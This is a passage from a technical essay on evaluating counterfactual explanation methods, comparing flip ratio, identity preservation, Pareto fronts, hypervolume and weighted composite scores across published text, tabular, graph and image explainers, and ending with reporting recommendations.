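A validity–identity curve for each round would lead to different advice. Because iFlip stops at the first success, a text that has flipped by round three keeps the same counterfactual in later rounds. A text that hasn't flipped already counts as a failure, so another round can't make its result worse. The curve after four rounds is therefore at least as high as the curve after three, at every τ. The average similarity can still fall, because heavily rewritten successes replace lightly edited failures. Extra rounds take computing time, and a user may not want the heavily rewritten texts, but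 a similarity threshold can remove those and keep the close ones.

### Pareto fronts and hypervolume

When each method or setting is plotted by its flip ratio and average similarity, some points can be compared without deciding which measure matters more. One point dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The points that no other point dominates form the Pareto front. Baia and Cavallaro used the same idea to discard counterfactuals for a single photograph, but here each point represents a whole method.

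These are some of Wang and colleagues' results for news articles, with the largest of their three language models doing the rewriting:

| Method | Flip ratio | Average similarity | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE | 0.416 | 0.707 | yes |
| CGG | 0.526 | 0.694 | yes |
| Causal What-Ifs | 0.636 | 0.461 | no |
| iFlip, confidence feedback | 0.890 | 0.468 | no |
| iFlip, written feedback | 0.900 | 0.527 | yes |
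| iFlip, combined feedback | 0.975 | 0.460 | yes |

iFlip with written feedback dominates Causal What-Ifs and the version with confidence feedback, so nobody who cares only about these two measures has a reason to use either. It doesn't dominate FIZLE or CGG, which flip far fewer predictions but stay closer to the original article. Choosing among the four methods on the front requires a view on how much similarity an extra flip is worth. On film reviews, the same language model leaves nothing to choose. iFlip with combined feedback has the highest flip ratio, 1.000, and the highest similarity, 0.896, so it is the whole front by itself.

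Hypervolume reduces a front to a single number. With two measures, it is the area of the region that the points dominate, measured from a reference point that represents the worst acceptable result. If the reference is a flip ratio of 0 and a similarity of 0, each point covers a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the area of their union. For iFlip on the news articles, the combined version covers 0.975 × 0.460 = 0.449. The version with written feedback adds 0.900 × (0.527 − 0.460) = 0.060, for a total of 0.509. The other iFlip versions add nothing because the version with written feedback dominates them. The three baselines together cover 0.421.

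The choice of reference point can reverse this result. If we treat a similarity of 0.3 as worthless and use it as the reference point, iFlip's hypervolume falls to 0.216 and the baselines' to 0.230. Adding a point can never reduce the hypervolume, so an explainer tested at twenty settings has an advantage over one tested at five. Here, iFlip has seven versions, compared with three baselines.

The area under a validity–identity curve is also a hypervolume, computed from the points (τ, V(τ)) with a reference point at a similarity of 0 and no flips. Compressing the similarity scale reversed the order of A and B because it added a strip below 0.4 in which every flip counts, much as lowering the reference point would.

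## Why no single number is enough

Hypervolume put different text explainers ahead depending on which similarity counted as worthless. Other summary scores depend on similar choices, for reasons that don't come down to any particular formula. The argument runs as follows:

1. For every measure, some useless explainer gets an excellent score.
2. The measures rank real explainers differently.
3. How much loss of identity is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for.
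4. A single score therefore either ignores a requirement or combines the requirements in a way that hides a value judgement.

### Useless explainers with excellent scores

An explainer can score perfectly on preserving identity by returning its input unchanged, and score well on changing the prediction by returning the same member of the target class for every input. More elaborate measures rule out these two simple failures but miss others.

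| Measure | Failure it doesn't detect | A check that helps |
|---|---|---|
| Flip ratio | The counterfactual is an unrelated member of the target class | Similarity to the original |
| Signed confidence change, COUT | An adversarial edit moved the probability | Transfer to a surrogate classifier |
| Non-adversarial flip rate | A meaningless pattern fools both classifiers | Looking at unfiltered outputs |
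| Graph edit distance | A single edit produces an impossible molecule | Rules of chemical bonding |
| Latent distance, cosine similarity | Nothing changed, or only things the encoder ignores | Flip ratio, a second encoder |
| Face verification accuracy | The prediction never flipped | Flip ratio |
| FID | Each person got someone else's portrait | Similarity between matched pairs |
| Validity–identity curve | An adversarial edit left the image almost unchanged | Transfer to a surrogate classifier |
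| Gain | The counterfactual shows a stranger | A same-person verifier |

The last row needs an argument, because *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* calls gain immune to meaningless edits. Suppose a classifier for blond hair relies on the person's sex, and an explainer given a blond woman's portrait returns a photograph of an unrelated blond man. The classifier now predicts "not blond". The teacher labels the photograph "blond", and it is added to the training data with that label. Enough such photographs would break the link between hair colour and sex, so gain should be high. But the two portraits differ in so many ways that nobody could tell from them why the classifier called the woman blond.

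These examples show that a high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a good explanation. A single measure may still be useful in practice, because nobody publishes an explainer that just returns its input. If every measure ranked the published explainers the same way, we could use whichever took the least compute.

### Published explainers in different orders

In *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, Mazzine and Martens (2021) tested ten explainers on 3,925 inputs from 22 datasets. CADEX flipped the most predictions (90%), while SEDC and SynAS changed the fewest features. Growing Spheres stayed closest to the original inputs, with a mean distance of 0.75, and CADEX came second with a mean of 4.3.

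The ranking changed when Mazzine and Martens also required the counterfactuals to be realistic. A realistic record can't give someone two blood types, for example, or contain a value outside the range found in the data. CADEX still succeeded on 65% of inputs, but Growing Spheres lost 77% of its successes. CADEX now ranked first on sparsity and on all three distance measures, even though its mean distance was 4.54 and the runner-up's was 1.5. This happened because the study ranked the explainers separately on each input and put failures last, so CADEX gained a place whenever a rival failed. Which explainer is best on distance can therefore depend on how we count failures.

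Those explainers are old, but newer ones for graphs disagree just as much. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* uses artificial graphs of about 25 nodes, each consisting of a random network with a small shape, called a motif, attached. The motif determines the class, so we know which part of the graph ought to matter. Motif proximity is the share of edge edits that touch it. Minimality tests whether an explainer made unnecessary edits, by applying subsets of them and counting how often the prediction stays the same. On the dataset with four classes, the results were:

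| Explainer | Validity | Edge edits | Drop in original class's probability | Minimality | Motif proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Random" baseline | 1.00 | 1.24 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| GCFExplainer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| CF² | 0.61 | 6.82 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| D4Explainer | 1.00 | 5.77 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| RSGG-CE | 1.00 | 4.29 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| GIST | 0.79 | 31.09 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

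CF² ranks first on motif proximity and on the drop in probability, but last on validity. Of the published explainers, RSGG-CE has the highest minimality and the lowest motif proximity. GCFExplainer's result of one edit is for the best counterfactual it found for each graph, but the first one it found took 29.66 edits on average.

### Trial and error as a baseline

Despite its name, the "Random" baseline is an exhaustive search that tries combinations of up to two deleted and two added edges until the prediction flips. On all four artificial datasets, it found a counterfactual for every graph, with at most 1.27 edits on average. On three real datasets, it often ran out of time, and its validity fell to between 0.44 and 0.65. It still flipped more predictions there than CF² or RSGG-CE, with fewer than two edits on average, but it took 43 to 59 seconds per graph. Someone who looked only at validity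 and the number of edits would prefer this search to several published explainers.

The paper states that the baseline scores low on motif proximity, and concludes that validity and size aren't enough to judge a counterfactual. Its figures only partly support the claim about low scores. The baseline scored 0.60, 0.24, 0.60 and 0.65 on the four datasets, ranking last on one, first or tied for first on two, and second on the other.

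A comparison with chance is more informative. One dataset has two motifs, a five-node ring and a five-node "house". If an edit counts as touching the motif when at least one of the edge's endpoints is in it, a randomly deleted edge would touch it about 25% of the time and a randomly added edge about 37%. The baseline's 0.60 is well above both rates. RSGG-CE and GIST, at 0.32 and 0.27, are no better than chance.

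The paper's conclusion is still right. On this dataset, the baseline's counterfactuals change a single edge, so a score of 0.60 means that 40% of those edges lie entirely outside the motif. On a related dataset, where a third class consists of motifs with one edge missing, the figure is 76%. The counterfactuals that change these outside edges have perfect validity and minimality and the smallest possible size, but they don't change the part of the graph that defines the class.

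A counterfactual whose edits fall far from the motif isn't necessarily wrong. Its purpose is to explain the classifier, and an auditor would want to know that an irrelevant edge can change the prediction. An added edge can also create a new five-node ring elsewhere in the graph, which is a sensible way to turn a "house" graph into a "ring" graph. Low motif proximity could therefore mean a poor explainer, a fragile classifier or a reasonable edit in an unexpected place. We have to look at the edits to find out which.

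### Ahead on flips and identity, with more ruined faces

In one comparison on portraits, an explainer leads on both validity and identity but may still be the worse choice. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) introduces C-VCE, an explainer that changes named concepts such as "smiling" inside an image generator, and compares it with L-DVCE, a diffusion-based explainer guided by a separate classifier.

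| | L-DVCE | C-VCE |
|---|---|---|
| Flip ratio | 0.9984 | 0.9788 |
| Identity preserved, according to a face network | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Face detector fails | 3.84% | 2.44% |
| Mean pixel change | 0.0227 | 0.0156 |

L-DVCE is slightly ahead on flips and identity, but the face detector fails on more of its outputs. The examples show damage such as glowing teeth and plastic-looking skin. All the gaps except the one in pixel change are small, and the study used one fixed random seed. It would also help to know how often the detector fails on the unedited portraits. Still, the comparison shows that a method can score well on both flip ratio and identity while producing some badly damaged images.

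### The acceptable loss depends on the use

Oueslati and colleagues also tried to add a beard to portraits of women with both explainers. L-DVCE flipped 74.83% of the predictions and C-VCE flipped 1.27%. The researchers consider the lower figure better because bearded women are very rare in the training data and L-DVCE's beards look pasted on. That is reasonable for someone who wants realistic portraits. But some women do have beards, and an auditor may want to know whether the classifier recognises them. For that auditor, C-VCE fails when it doesn't add the beard, so the two users disagree on whether a high flip ratio is good.

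People disagree about how much of the input's identity a counterfactual explanation should preserve, as with the counterfactual that changed a law student's race. No measurement can settle this, because they disagree about what the explanation is for.

Stepka, Lango and Stefanowski (2024), in *A Multi-Criteria Approach for Selecting an Explanation from the Set of Counterfactuals*, make the same point about choosing among several counterfactuals for one input. They write that if each is better on a different criterion, no objective comparison is possible, and the choice largely depends on the user's preferences. Without using those preferences, they discard counterfactuals that don't flip the prediction or that change something the person can't change. They then discard those that another counterfactual dominates, which removes about 80% of the candidates on average.

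### Weighted composites

One objection is that we can state our preferences as weights and add everything up. Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, do this with their CFE Score, where lower is better:

score = 0.35 · queries + 0.25 · distance + 0.15 · total change + 0.125 · (1 − plausibility) + 0.125 · (1 − validity)

"Queries" is the number of times the explainer runs the classifier. Distance is the straight-line distance between x and x', and total change is the sum of the absolute feature changes. The formula rescales each of these three terms so that the best explainer in the comparison gets 0 and the worst gets 1. The paper's proposed explainer is also called ACE but is unrelated to the image explainer of that name, so it appears here as "sampling ACE".

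For one record in a diabetes dataset, they ran each explainer 100 times. The published figures are enough to recompute the score in other ways:

| Explainer | Published weights | Equal weights | Published weights, without MOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling ACE | 0.244 | 0.254 | 0.376 |
| BayCon | 0.358 | 0.413 | 0.497 |
| Growing Spheres | 0.378 | 0.244 | 0.378 |
| MOC | 0.447 | 0.450 | – |

With equal weights, Growing Spheres ranks first. If we change only the weight on queries and keep the others in proportion, sampling ACE ranks first once queries get more than about a quarter of the total weight. Guerrero and Rojas set the query weight at 0.35 because they assume a user who pays a third party for every query. Sampling ACE needed 71 queries, while Growing Spheres needed 28,013. A patient who pays nothing for queries would care more that the Growing Spheres counterfactual was six times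 closer to the original record. Both users' weights are reasonable, but the published score is based only on the first user's.

The last column is more troubling because the scores change even though the weights don't. Leaving out MOC, the explainer with the worst score, drops BayCon from second place to third and shrinks sampling ACE's lead over Growing Spheres from 0.13 to 0.002. MOC made the largest edits, so it set the top of the distance scale and made the differences between the other three look small. An explainer's score therefore depends on which other explainers are included in the comparison.

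A weighted sum also lets an explainer make up for failed flips with short distances. If the original record is typical of the data, an explainer that returned it unchanged would score 0.125, which beats everything in the table. Guerrero and Rojas rule out this extreme case by giving no score to a method that never succeeds, but a method that fails in some runs can still score well. For one record in another dataset, Blood, MOC got the best score, 0.15, although it found a counterfactual in only 66% of runs. Sampling ACE found one in every run and scored 0.38.

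Stepka and colleagues avoid explicit weights. They imagine an ideal counterfactual that combines the best value found on each criterion, and choose the real candidate closest to it. This treats the criteria as equally important, and the choice still depends on which other candidates are present. Suppose candidate P scores 0.90 for similarity and 0.50 for plausibility, and candidate Q scores 0.60 and 0.75. The ideal is then (0.90, 0.75), and P is chosen because it is 0.25 away while Q is 0.30 away. Adding a candidate R with scores of 0.20 and 1.00 moves the ideal to (0.90, 1.00). P is now 0.50 away and Q is 0.39 away, so Q is chosen, even though P and Q have not changed and R is the farthest from the ideal.

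### Fitting the weights to people's ratings

The weights would be less arbitrary if they predicted which counterfactuals people find helpful. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a relationship in three tabular datasets, about poisonous mushrooms, obesity levels and heart disease. The study used 85 counterfactuals that flipped the prediction, all generated by one explainer. The 167 participants, recruited online, each rated twelve counterfactuals, so each counterfactual got about 24 ratings. They rated, on a four-point scale, whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. Answers to the five questions were similar enough that the researchers averaged them into one quality score.

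They compared the ratings with seven automated measures:

- the number of changed features
- the distance from the original
- the distance from the training data
- how independent the changed features are of one another
- the confidence of two different classifiers in the target class
- a "trust score", which is high if the counterfactual lies much closer to training examples of its predicted class than to those of any other class
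- how many of the features that matter most to the classifier were changed

Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the quality score, at 0.307, which corresponds to about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were weaker than 0.1. Some correlations were stronger within single datasets. For mushrooms, the number of changed features and three other measures had correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 with the quality score and some individual questions. For obesity levels, a partly different set of measures had positive correlations of 0.37 to 0.52. For heart disease, none was significant. We would expect about six of the 126 correlations across the three datasets to pass the usual 5% test by chance.

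Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more comprehensive explanations for obesity levels. The direction of these preferences is uncertain, though, because "definitely yes" was coded as 1 and "definitely no" as 4. Unless the scale was reversed before the analysis, a negative correlation between ratings and the number of changes would mean that people liked more changes. The overall correlations are weak either way.

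Combining measures didn't help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations of the seven measures, with five kinds of predictive model, and tested each on counterfactuals it hadn't been fitted to. On average, every kind of model for which they give a figure did worse than guessing the mean rating. For satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations, the case they present in detail, the best model used three measures and explained 33% of the variation. Adding more measures made the predictions worse. The 33% is probably too optimistic, since it is the best of many attempts on only 25 counterfactuals.

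A study of this size can reliably detect only strong correlations, of about 0.5 or more, within a dataset. It is therefore good evidence that none of these measures is a close substitute for people's ratings, but it can't rule out moderate relationships. It also provides little evidence about the trade-off between validity and identity, because every counterfactual was valid and nobody asked whether it still described the same person or mushroom. Ratings are also an imperfect standard, because one of the five questions was about the model's prediction, not the explanation, and people can be satisfied with an explanation that misleads them. For now, though, nobody can claim that a composite's weights reflect what users want unless they have tested this for the task in question.

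### A fixed identity limit

Another way to avoid weights is to set a limit. A hospital could discard every counterfactual that fails a same-eye test, then compare explainers by the share of inputs that still have a valid counterfactual. This share is V at a single threshold, and using it is often the best way to make a decision. Choosing the limit is still a value judgement, but one that everyone can see and object to. Because validity–identity curves can cross, a different limit may produce a different ranking.

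A limit also doesn't remove the need for other measures. Suppose we accept only the portraits edited by L-DVCE and C-VCE that the face network matches to the original. At least 94.9% of L-DVCE's outputs both flip the prediction and match, even if no output fails both tests. C-VCE's share is at most 94.5%, so L-DVCE ranks higher even though it ruins faces.

But a face network can't properly compare an image in which the detector finds no face. If the reported identity scores cover only the images with a detected face, and we count the rest as failures, the share of matches falls to 91.4% for L-DVCE and 92.2% for C-VCE, and L-DVCE no longer has a clear lead. Even with an agreed limit, which method scores higher can depend on how we count the images that the network can't process.

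### One downstream test

The remaining objection is that explanations exist to teach, so we should measure only how much they teach. When the learner is a model, this is how much the model improves when retrained on the counterfactuals.

Gain can vary widely between runs. On the artificial Square images, the image explainer ACE averaged a gain of 38.8% over four runs, with a standard deviation of 38.8. Two runs at about 78% and two at zero would produce those figures. On tissue slides where the classifier had learned to recognise the hospital instead of the tumour, DiDAE averaged 35.0% with a standard deviation of 10.0, while SCE's only run gave 22.2%.

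Gain can also make a small improvement look large when the classifier is already accurate. Repairing the railway-track shortcut produced a gain of 21.6% but raised accuracy only from 96.4% to 97.2%. Before the repair, the classifier had misclassified two of the 45 test images that showed tracks.

Testing what people learn from an explanation would be a more direct way to measure whether it serves its purpose, but we would still have to decide what they should learn. A refused applicant and an auditor have different questions, so one may learn a great deal from a counterfactual and the other nothing. Liedeker and colleagues also cite studies in which counterfactuals improved comprehension without increasing trust or satisfaction, or did the reverse, so the result depends on which outcome the experimenter measures. If the purpose is fixed and someone can afford the study, such a test is better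 evidence than any automated score. But a poor result doesn't show whether the edited inputs were adversarial, unrealistic or of the wrong person, and a good result may not apply to another purpose.

### What to report

A comparison of explainers should use the same inputs and the same classifier throughout, and report at least the following:

- The flip ratio over all inputs attempted, because an explainer can otherwise look good by answering only the easy ones. The paper should also say how many attempts it allowed and whether it scored the first counterfactual or the best, since for GCFExplainer that was the difference between 30 edits and one.
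- The share of flips that transfer to a surrogate classifier, because f can't reveal its own adversarial examples.
- A measure of what stayed the same, chosen for the material, such as a face or same-eye verifier for images of individuals, or separate counts of atom and bond changes for molecules. A similarity score needs the score of random pairs beside it, because 0.9 means different things for different encoders.
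- V at a threshold chosen in advance for a stated use, along with the full curve. Separate averages don't show whether the counterfactuals that flip the prediction are also the ones that preserve identity, and readers with another use in mind need the other thresholds.
- The share of outputs that could be real, such as molecules that obey the bonding rules, portraits with a detectable face or records with only one blood type. This requirement reordered the explainers for tabular data, and the flip ratio and identity score together missed the damaged portraits.
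- The same figures for simple baselines that any explainer should beat, including the unchanged input, the nearest real example that f assigns to the target class and, for small graphs, a search over one or two edits.
- A random, unfiltered sample of counterfactuals, because a reader can spot a mask painted over a face even when the edit fooled both classifiers.
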